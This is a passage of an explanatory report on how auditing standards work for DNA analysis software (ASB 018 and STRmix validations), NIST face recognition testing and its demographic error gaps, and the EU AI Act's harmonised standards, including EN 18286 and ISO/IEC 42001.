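4. **Missing data.** Auditors need a rule for how many applicants can be missing before a result becomes unusable, and should report how far the missing applicants could change the ratio. Under the federal guidelines, if an employer has kept no records and a group is under-represented in the job, agencies may infer adverse impact. That gives employers a reason to collect the data.

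The EEOC has sent a proposal to the White House for review that would rescind decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 federal guidelines. New York's formula would remain, because it is in the city's own rules.

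## DNA analysis software: a validation standard that weak audits can meet

Auditors of New York hiring tools have a formula but no pass mark. The national standard for testing DNA software in American crime laboratories has neither and only lists the properties to examine. A laboratory can therefore comply by running weak tests, and a court may still treat its compliance as a sign that the results are reliable.

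### What the software calculates

A swab from a gun or a door handle often contains DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly such a mixture supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. STRmix is one of the two leading programs. In March 2025 its makers reported that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*.

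The software's output is a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the DNA data if the person contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim that the person contributed to the sample, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Suppose a sample comes from one person and shows variants A and B at one location in the genome. These make up 10% and 20% of the variants found there in the population, so a random person has a 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4% chance of having both. If the suspect has both, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25. If a second location gives a ratio of 10, the combined ratio is 25 × 10 = 250.

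The odds that the DNA is the suspect's also depend on the other evidence, so a ratio of 250 doesn't mean they are 250 to 1. If the other evidence leaves 1,001 equally likely people, including the suspect, the odds are 1 to 1,000 before the DNA test and 250 to 1,000 after it, a probability of 20%. Real ratios are often far larger because laboratories combine many locations. *Internal Validation of STRmix™ v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data*, a report by New York City's forensic laboratory (NYC OCME), gives an example with 22 locations and a ratio of 3.3 × 10³¹. An allowance for shared ancestry reduces it to 6.7 × 10²⁵.

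Mixtures of DNA from several people are harder to analyze. According to a City of San Diego document, STRmix tries many combinations of genetic profiles and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 based on how well it explains the measurements. But an analyst first has to tell the program how many people contributed. Each person has at most two variants at a location, so five variants mean at least three people. Analysts can easily count too few, because people share variants. If three people have the pairs AB, AC and BC, only three variants appear, and the sample looks like a mixture of two people.

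### What ASB 018 requires

Laboratories have to validate, or test, the software before they use it in casework. Each laboratory has to run its own tests in addition to the developer's, because results also depend on its chemicals, instruments, settings and analysts. The *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (ASB 018, 2020), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' Standards Board, sets requirements for both the developer's tests and the laboratory's.

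Under ASB 018, each laboratory must "address" four properties:

- Accuracy: whether the likelihood ratio matches a calculation by hand or with another program.
- Sensitivity: whether the software supports the presence of people who did contribute.
- Specificity: whether it supports the absence of people who did not.
- Precision: how much the ratio varies when the laboratory runs the same data again.

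The laboratory must use samples of known composition that represent its casework, including some with degraded DNA or very little DNA. It must also evaluate the inputs that analysts choose and "consider" what happens when they overestimate or underestimate the number of contributors. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader approves the documents that show compliance.

The main aim of a laboratory's validation is to set limits on how it uses the software. A laboratory might find, for example, that the software works well for up to four contributors and decide not to analyse samples with five. ASB 018 defines a laboratory's validation as including the "determination of limitations of the system", but it does not define a limitation or require the laboratory to state any.

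### Five reports, read leniently

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Angela Jin and four colleagues treat these validations as audits. They are second-party audits because the laboratory is the developer's customer, though one that already wants to use the product. Jin and colleagues studied all five reports they found in a public repository, more than 280 pages in total. Two came from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and the Maryland State Police.

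They extracted every "shall" requirement that applied to a laboratory's own validation. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive interpretation to find out how little a laboratory could do and still comply.

| Requirement in ASB 018 | What was enough to comply |
|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Some part of the report addresses each |
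| Evaluate inputs that vary from run to run | One experiment that changes an input |
| "Consider" the effect of miscounting contributors | Some discussion of the effect on the system's behaviour |
| Perform "sufficient" studies of variability | Two samples that capture one source of variability |
| Evaluate which sample types, and how many samples, are appropriate | A claim that the samples suit the intended use |

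On this reading, all five audits complied. Jin and colleagues then compared the reports with the aims of the standard and found gaps at each of five stages of an audit: choosing the scope, setting expectations, testing performance, judging the results and communicating them.

### From vague wording to weak tests

In casework, the likelihood ratio depends on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors as well as on the software. When the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories tested sensitivity and specificity, they gave STRmix the true number. New York used estimates, because analysts never know the true number in a real case. In its 2021 audit, five trained analysts reached a consensus on each sample but counted too few people in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Some of the undercounts came with false negatives, meaning ratios that wrongly counted against a real contributor. The Palm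 Beach and Maryland tests could not show how often this would happen in those laboratories' casework.

ASB 018 allows this because it covers the four properties in one requirement and the analyst's inputs in another. A laboratory can use the true numbers in its main tests, then change them in a separate experiment and note only whether the ratio rises or falls. This counts as having "considered" the effect, even though the laboratory hasn't measured how many more errors the changes cause.

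ASB 018 requires the laboratory to validate the system, but it also doesn't specify which tasks the laboratory can leave to the developer. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, a developer of STRmix, submitted the summary and data files for the audit.

None of the laboratories clearly defined acceptable performance in advance. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It had not stated what it expected, so it could have said the same about much worse results. The standard's definition of validation mentions "predetermined specifications", but the standard does not require laboratories to write any down.

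The number of samples varied widely, and no report explained why its number was sufficient. To test sensitivity and specificity, Maryland used 30 two-person mixtures, while New York used 169 in 2021. If the software made no errors on 30 mixtures, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its error rate would still be almost 10%. With no errors on 169 mixtures, the limit would be below 2%. To test precision, Maryland repeated runs on a single four-person sample.

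In all five audits, the laboratories tested accuracy only on one-person samples, which are among the easiest. ASB 018 also lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable. New York's likelihood ratios matched its hand calculations to five digits, but it made those calculations with a spreadsheet from STRmix's developers. This comparison is a reasonable check of the arithmetic but provides very little information about difficult mixtures.

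Errors did not lead to limits on the kinds of samples that laboratories could analyse. In one experiment, NYC OCME used more DNA than recommended in 34 one-person samples. The software gave a high ratio for the right person in 26 of them and failed to run on three. In the other five, it settled on the wrong variants at one location, which gave that location a ratio of zero. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each location, so it was also zero. The laboratory wrote that such results are "recognizable by trained analysts", who should dilute the sample and run it again. Jin and colleagues point out that the audit did not test whether analysts would notice, though they may well do so. After several false negatives, Colorado's report only advised analysts to "exhibit caution".

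Some laboratories decided to report weak ratios, such as those between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive. This helps with borderline results, but a false positive with a ratio of one million would still reach the court.

Outsiders can't easily check the conclusions either. New York's first report plotted the ratios for people who had not contributed, including several false positives, but did not list the values. The standard requires laboratories to document their studies, but says only that they "should" do so in a way that lets others reproduce them, and its foreword defines "should" as a recommendation.

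### Limits of the evidence

Jin and colleagues expect that about a hundred American validation reports on STRmix exist, so five is a small sample, and all five cover the same product. Some reports outside the repository are also public, such as the City of San Diego's *STRmix v2.6 Validation and Performance Check* (2019). The five also resemble one another because the laboratories relied on the same outside guidelines and on a template from STRmix's developers.

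Three of the audits predate ASB 018, and Maryland's is the only one described as following it. During drafting, the AAFS Standards Board said the standard was "not meant to be a retroactive requirement", though the final text advises laboratories to review older validations. The three older reports are therefore poor evidence of how laboratories responded to the standard, but much better evidence that a laboratory could meet it without changing anything.

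An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. The researchers also had to infer the standard's aims, partly from AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, which states that such factsheets are not meant to interpret a standard. Two of the five often testify as expert witnesses about this kind of evidence, which gives them relevant experience but also a stake in the debate.

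Texas provides limited evidence of how laboratories adopt the standard in practice. The state's Department of Public Safety laboratories adopted ASB 018 partially in October 2023 and fully in May 2025, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*. The provisions missing from the partial adoption concerned documentation, not testing.

### Validation ranges in court

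When deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, American federal judges consider factors including the technique's error rate and whether standards control its use. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania counted compliance with ASB 018 and another set of guidelines in favour of admitting the software's results. If weak audits can meet ASB 018, that reasoning gives compliance with it too much weight.

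Other judges have looked at what the laboratory tested. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), San Diego's police laboratory reported a likelihood ratio of 542 million linking the defendant to a handgun. It had validated STRmix for up to five contributors, and its analyst estimated that the sample had five. The judge excluded the result because the sample probably had at least six, according to the ruling, which FindLaw published as *Order Granting Motion to Exclude DNA Evidence*. Dan Krane, the defence's expert and a co-author of *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, had found twelve variants at several locations. The analyst considered two of them artefacts of the measurement.

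The judge relied heavily on studies of how accurately analysts count the people whose DNA is in a sample. In one, analysts from 31 laboratories misjudged 64% of five-person samples and every six-person sample, always by counting too few people. In San Diego's validation, the analyst had misjudged 45% of the five-person samples. Nobody had told the analyst that the people in the car with the gun included a mother and daughter, who necessarily share genetic variants.

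San Diego had the kind of limit that ASB 018 is meant to produce but still ran the sample. A limit of five contributors gives little protection if analysts routinely mistake six people for five, so an audit has to test the analyst's estimate together with the software. Validation ranges have affected other cases too. A federal court excluded results outside the laboratory's range in *United States v. Johnston* (2025), and another admitted some results and excluded others in *United States v. Lewis* (2020), as Jin and colleagues report.

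### The case for flexible wording

The people who drafted ASB 018 knew about the risk. One commenter warned that laboratories could meet the standard with studies that were "wholly inadequate". The AAFS Standards Board replied that the comment gave no specifics. Other commenters proposed specific requirements, such as compulsory tests on mixtures of relatives and on wrong numbers of contributors. The Board added general requirements on both subjects but rejected more detailed ones as "overly proscriptive".

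Its best argument was that laboratories need different sample sizes. One laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures and decide not to analyse such samples, while another that plans to analyse them needs to test many more. This is a good reason not to set one minimum for everyone. But the same commenter had suggested that each laboratory justify its own number instead, and the argument doesn't explain why that isn't required.

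Another commenter asked how much variation between runs was acceptable. The Board accepted the comment and added that precision studies should show the range of values to expect, but it did not say how a laboratory should decide whether that range is acceptable. In a second round of comments, it made the requirement on miscounting mandatory by changing "should" to "shall", but kept the verb "consider", which is as hard to verify as an "appropriate" justification in an audit of a hiring tool.

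Detailed rules can also favour one product. Perlin (2025), in *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*, objects that another forensic body's draft guidelines focus on problems that arise with STRmix. Perlin is chief scientist at Cybergenetics, which makes the rival program TrueAllele and so has a commercial interest in broader rules, but the concern is still legitimate for a standard that has to cover programs with different designs.

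As a compromise, Jin and colleagues propose that a standard could require each laboratory to state which samples it intends to analyse and what performance it would accept, without prescribing either. The standard could also specify who does each task and the minimum they must do. Jin and colleagues want defence lawyers and other outsiders to help write such standards, because laboratories prefer flexibility. Under these rules, Maryland could still have accepted a false negative rate of 16%, but it would have had to state that rate before the test, and a lawyer could have challenged it.

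This would make individual audits easier to check, but comparing laboratories would also require common test samples. Such a comparison seems feasible for the analyst's part of the work. One study cited in the Ortiz ruling tested 134 analysts from 67 laboratories on counting contributors, and only 5% correctly identified the five-person mixtures.

### The revision of ASB 018

The AAFS Standards Board has approved work on a new edition (*ASB Newsletter*, 2025). The planned scope now includes developing and verifying the protocol that a laboratory follows in casework (NIST, *OSAC Standards Bulletin*, 2025). This could fill an important gap. When a commenter on the first edition asked for guidance on samples outside the tested range, the Board replied that such guidance belonged in a protocol for interpreting results, not in a validation standard.

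The 2020 edition of ASB 018 still appears to be current. NIST's list of draft forensic standards, *Open for Comment at OSAC*, did not include a revised version in mid-November 2026.

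## Face recognition: a field with a common quantitative test

Each American laboratory that validates STRmix chooses its own samples, so nobody can properly compare their error rates. Developers of face recognition software can send it to NIST, which runs competing algorithms on the same photographs, withheld from the developers, and publishes the results. NIST called this programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, and now calls the part that deals with identity the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. NIST fixes the data, the procedure and the metrics, but does not set a pass mark.

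### How a developer enters the test

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list for another photograph, and outputs a similarity score. In one-to-one verification, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, such as a traveller and the picture in a passport. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database of known faces, called a gallery, for an unknown one. NIST tests both. Its instructions for a related test on video, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, list the steps for entering:

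1. The developer signs a participation agreement.
2. It adapts its software to a programming interface that NIST has published, so that NIST can run every entry in the same way.
3. It runs the software through NIST's validation package, encrypts the result and gives NIST a download link.

NIST then runs the algorithm as a black box, so the developer doesn't have to reveal its code. NIST keeps the test photographs private, so the developer can't train the software on them. Entry is free, but NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* rules out anonymous entries and says results will appear under the developer's name.

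NIST used to hold a test every two to four years. Companies asked for more frequent tests, and in 2017 NIST began accepting algorithms at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). NIST now lets each developer submit one algorithm every four months in the main tracks.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

The software treats two photographs as the same person if their similarity score reaches a threshold. To measure errors in verification, NIST compares many pairs of photographs for which it already knows the answer, and calculates two rates:

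- False match rate = pairs of different people that score at or above the threshold ÷ all pairs of different people
- False non-match rate = pairs of the same person that score below the threshold ÷ all pairs of the same person

One-to-many searches have equivalent rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return someone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person. Searching is harder than verification because, to avoid a false positive, a stranger has to score below the threshold against every face in the gallery.

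Each developer uses its own scale for scores, so a threshold of 0.8 in one product is not equivalent to 0.8 in another. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same overall false match rate, then compares false non-match rates. For example, the table of false non-match rates by region of birth in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* uses thresholds set for an overall false match rate of one in 100,000.

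Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) measured the trade-off between the two errors for the software that British police use to search custody photographs. This table converts the rates in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) into numbers of searches:

| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches for people in the gallery | False positives per 1,000 searches for people outside it |
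|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Suppose the police run 1,000 searches, each for a different person, and 100 of those people are in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.80, the software finds 99 of them and returns a wrong person for about 24 of the other 900. At 0.70, it finds practically all 100 but returns a wrong person for about 293 of the others. An airline that boards passengers by face needs false positives to be very rare, because staff seldom check the matches. A detective who looks at every candidate may accept more false positives.

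### The 2019 study of demographic differences

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested whether error rates differed between groups. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots and photographs from visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings.

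False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. On the high-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests the training data matter. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

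The researchers used the same threshold for every group, because a real system can't normally adjust its threshold to whoever is in the photograph. Most academic studies had instead compared false negatives at equal false positive rates, which hides the difference in false positive rates, the one that turned out to be largest.

*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the American technology think tank ITIF, objected that the best algorithms did much better. At thresholds where White men had one false match in 10,000 comparisons, more than half of the 17 most accurate algorithms had three or fewer for Black men, Asian men and White women. That comparison leaves out Black women. NIST's announcement of its study had highlighted their higher rate of false positives in searches of FBI mugshots. The announcement, reproduced in Price (2019), *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face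 Recognition*, also reported that the most equitable algorithms in those searches were among the most accurate. The two readings are compatible because large differences were common, but a careful buyer could avoid most of them.

### Results since then

Accuracy has improved a great deal. In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) described searches for his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people. Current algorithms could find it even from a full-profile photograph taken ten years later. The remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries. Identical twins also still cause false matches.

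Demographic differences persist. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm in Grother's talk falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of young men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, a 15-fold difference. For one-to-many searches, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from December 2025, gives an example in which East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as Eastern European women. In another example, no group had more than three times as many. NIST's gallery contains 3.4 times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, which gives the software more chances to confuse them. That could explain a gap of about three times, but not 200.

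The size of the reported gap also depends on which groups the tester compares. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor article, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the system that performed best in March 2025. With that system, false positives were 358 times as common among women over 65 from West Africa as among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. NIST's table of false match rates divides people into 50 groups by region, age and sex. The ratio between the two most extreme groups will usually be larger than the ratio between men and women or between two regions.

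### The international standard for demographic differences

ISO/IEC 19795-10, which ISO (2024) published that October, tells testers how to estimate and report differences between groups. It does not say how large a difference is acceptable. According to NIST, it requires two summary measures:

- Maximum over geometric mean = the highest group's error rate ÷ the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For *n* groups, the geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of their rates.
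- The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It runs from 0, if every group has the same error rate, to 1, if one group has all the errors. A common version divides the average difference between pairs of groups by twice the average rate.

NPL did not report these measures, but they are easy to calculate from its false positive rates:

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
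|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Maximum over geometric mean | undefined | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Both measures improve as the threshold falls, although every group gets far more false positives. A police force that looked only at these measures might choose a threshold of 0.70, the worst of the three settings for everyone in the gallery. At 0.80 the first measure cannot be calculated, because White men had no false positives and the geometric mean is zero. Auditors need the rates for each group as well as the summary measures.

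### What made a common test possible

Face recognition is an unusually narrow task. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and the government records that come with the photographs show which is true, apart from occasional labelling errors. By contrast, an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and testers of language models often disagree about what a correct answer is.

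American agencies had also collected millions of suitable photographs through ordinary work at borders, visa offices and police stations. A private tester would struggle to assemble such a set. NIST could use the images without publishing them, and it had no product of its own to favour.

Buyers gave developers a reason to take part. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's results that their software used a high-performing algorithm, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They still asked NPL to test it under operational conditions. This was sensible because NIST does not offer its benchmarks as certification or purchasing decisions. Grother and colleagues add that they tested prototypes, which developers did not necessarily sell in that form, and advise owners to measure their own system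 on their own images.

### The test of the British police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and British forces search it about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator looks at the faces the software returns and passes any likely match to an investigator, who is supposed to look for other evidence.

NPL tested the database's Cognitec software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 custody images. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so its accuracy was almost identical for every group. But a search without a threshold always returns candidates, even if the person is not in the gallery. Grother and colleagues point out that the false positive rate is then 100% for everyone, and the outcome depends on the human reviewer.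 Neither NIST's study nor NPL's test covered the human review.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives but found only 87% of Black people who were in the gallery, compared with 91% of White and 98% of Asian people. At 0.80, misses were rare in every group, but false positives were about 100 times as common in searches for Black women as for White women. In a criminal investigation, a miss may let an offender escape, whereas a false positive can make someone a suspect when their only connection to the case is an old custody photograph.

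The mix of people the police search for also matters. When NPL reweighted its results to match arrest figures, using a threshold of 0.70, White men made up 29% of the top-ranked false candidates, the largest share, and Black women 9%. NPL concludes that the mix of searches can affect equity more than the algorithm's bias does. This is true of the total numbers, but Black women account for only 1% of arrests in the same figures and White men for 69%, so Black women are still heavily over-represented among the false candidates.

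The Home Office has not disclosed the threshold that the police use, but it says the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches at that setting. In NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large.

Real searches probably produce more false positives than NPL's test did. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, while police often have only a still from a security camera. Grother warns that very low-resolution images can raise the false match rate. The police gallery is also about 100 times as large. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% with 19 million images. This estimate is rough, because NIST cautions that some search algorithms don't follow such a simple model.

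### What followed the test

Police chiefs knew of NPL's findings long before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The two percentages don't measure how many of the lost leads were correct, so they can't show whether the higher threshold made the police less effective or mainly spared them false leads.

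The Home Office published NPL's report in December 2025. It said it had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant demographic variation, and that the police had reissued their guidance on checking matches. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, said the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

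A newer version might have avoided some of the problem. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were still using software from 2020, although Cognitec had updated it several times and NIST's public tests had recorded improvements.

The Home Office then asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the system. The inspectorate's November 2026 report found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users had also uploaded blurred photographs or images with several faces. An algorithm with excellent results in NIST's tests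 could still contribute to all of these failures.

The government announced a new legal framework the same month. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body could start by requiring forces to record what happens after each match. According to inspection figures cited by CaraComp, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and got at least one possible match in 74% of them, but the figures don't show how often the software found the right person.

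## The EU AI Act's technical standards: the management system came first

NIST measures how accurate face recognition software is but sets no minimum. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of face recognition, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but leaves the measurements to technical standards. At the start of December 2026, providers could rely on only one such standard, which covers how a company manages its work, not how well its AI system performs.

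### From legal duties to harmonised standards

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Its provider, usually the company that develops and sells it, must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these requirements are broad, such as the one that test data be "sufficiently representative".

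An invented example for a hiring tool shows how a standard could make that phrase checkable:

| Level of detail | Requirement | What an inspector can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Test data are sufficiently representative | Very little without further criteria |
| Procedure | The provider records who is likely to apply for the jobs and compares them with the people in the test data | Whether the comparison exists and is correct |
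| Measurement | The provider reports recall for each age group, with a 95% confidence interval | How well the tool works for each group |
| Minimum value | Each age group includes at least 300 qualified applicants, and no group's recall is more than five points below the highest | Whether the tool passes |

EU product law has left technical details to standards since 1985. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write the standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts each one and sends it to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. Once a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

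That citation gives providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. For example, an authority might suspect that a hiring tool overlooks good applicants over 50. If the provider followed a cited standard on accuracy, the authority has to show that the tool breaks the law. Without such a standard, the provider has to show that the tool complies.

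The presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers, as the European Commission's request to the two organisations specifies. A provider that follows a standard on quality management therefore gains no presumption that its system is accurate.

### When a provider can assess itself

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive purposes on the list, including hiring, Article 43 lets providers do this themselves. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to approve the system before it goes on sale, although authorities can investigate it later. By contrast, New York City requires independent audits of hiring tools, and the EU requires them for large platforms under the Digital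 Services Act.

Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, are under a stricter rule. They can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments. Providers of AI in medical devices and similar products follow the procedure in the law that covers those products, which often involves a notified body too.

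The shortage of standards therefore affects companies differently. If the high-risk rules applied today, a face recognition company would need an outside assessment, because no cited standard covers accuracy or data. A hiring software company could still assess itself, but without an agreed method.

### The state of the standards in December 2026

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 they set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that their boards asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also let drafts skip the final formal vote after a positive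 public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the EU adopted in 2026, gave providers more time. It postponed the rules for the listed sensitive purposes from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble, published on EUR-Lex, mentions the delayed standards.

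CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The table shows how this standard and the main drafts, which have the prefix "prEN", correspond to the Act.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
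| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 |

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, listed all nine drafts as "under development" in July. The sheet doesn't distinguish early drafts from those close to publication. In late October, the European Parliament's timeline still described everything except EN 18286 as under development.

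While EN 18286 was in public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC expected the risk management draft to follow soon and hoped to publish the others shortly afterwards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. They were too optimistic and now seem unlikely to finish the whole set by the end of the year.

The new legal dates leave less time to finish the standards than they appear to. After EN 18286 was adopted, the Commission took 94 days to cite it. If citing the other standards takes as long, CEN and CENELEC have to adopt them by the end of August 2027 for the citations to appear before the rules for hiring tools and similar systems apply. Companies would then have no time to adjust their products, so in practice they need the standards much earlier.

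The management system standard was probably the easiest to finish because the same questions suit every provider, whereas tests have to vary with the task. Even within computer vision, a program that labels whole images needs different metrics from one that locates objects in them, so JTC 21 is also drafting a taxonomy of computer vision tasks, prEN 18288.

### What auditors can verify under EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

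EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes further and says the standard "changes everything". The official abstract, on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in an organisation of any sector. Because the standard applies so broadly, it is unsuitable for setting an error rate.

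ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard from 2023, is voluntary and applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The European Commission asked for a separate European standard because ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions don't match the quality management that the Act requires. A company following ISO/IEC 42001 manages AI according to its own policy and objectives. It must also assess the effects on individuals and society, but it isn't working towards the Act's specific legal requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

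Despite this difference, an auditor using either standard can check similar things about testing, data and monitoring. The table describes EN 18286 by the Article 17 duties it supports.

| Subject | Article 17, supported by EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Written procedures for tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | Documented validation measures and criteria for using them | Test data, metrics and acceptable error rate |
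| Data | Procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and analysing data | Documented requirements for data quality, and data that meet them | Number of people from each group |
| Monitoring after release | A system for collecting and reviewing information on performance | A decision on what to monitor, how and when | The decline in performance that triggers a repair or withdrawal |

Suppose one provider tests its hiring tool every month on 5,000 past applicants and requires it to find 90% of the qualified ones. Another tests a similar tool once a year on 200 applicants and requires only 60%. Both have a written procedure, a criterion and signed records of every test. An auditor could criticise the second plan, but neither standard contains a number to support the criticism.

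A quality management audit could still find serious problems, such as the weak access controls that the Netherlands Court of Audit reported.

The European standard may also involve less outside scrutiny than the voluntary one. A hiring software company can check itself against EN 18286, while a company that wants an accredited certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 needs an audit by a certification body.

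### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds rules for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The two standards cover things such as auditors' competence, their impartiality and the time they need for an audit. An accreditation body, usually a national authority, can check whether a certification firm meets both standards.

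This arrangement addresses a problem New York City left open when it required audits of hiring tools without licensing auditors. It should make it harder for companies looking for a lenient auditor to get an accredited certificate from someone who knows nothing about AI. It should also make audits more similar in length and thoroughness.

However, a management audit under ISO/IEC 42006 still doesn't test the product. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that implies the product itself conforms. An employer can conclude from a vendor's certification that the vendor has a working system for managing AI, but not that its hiring tool makes few mistakes.

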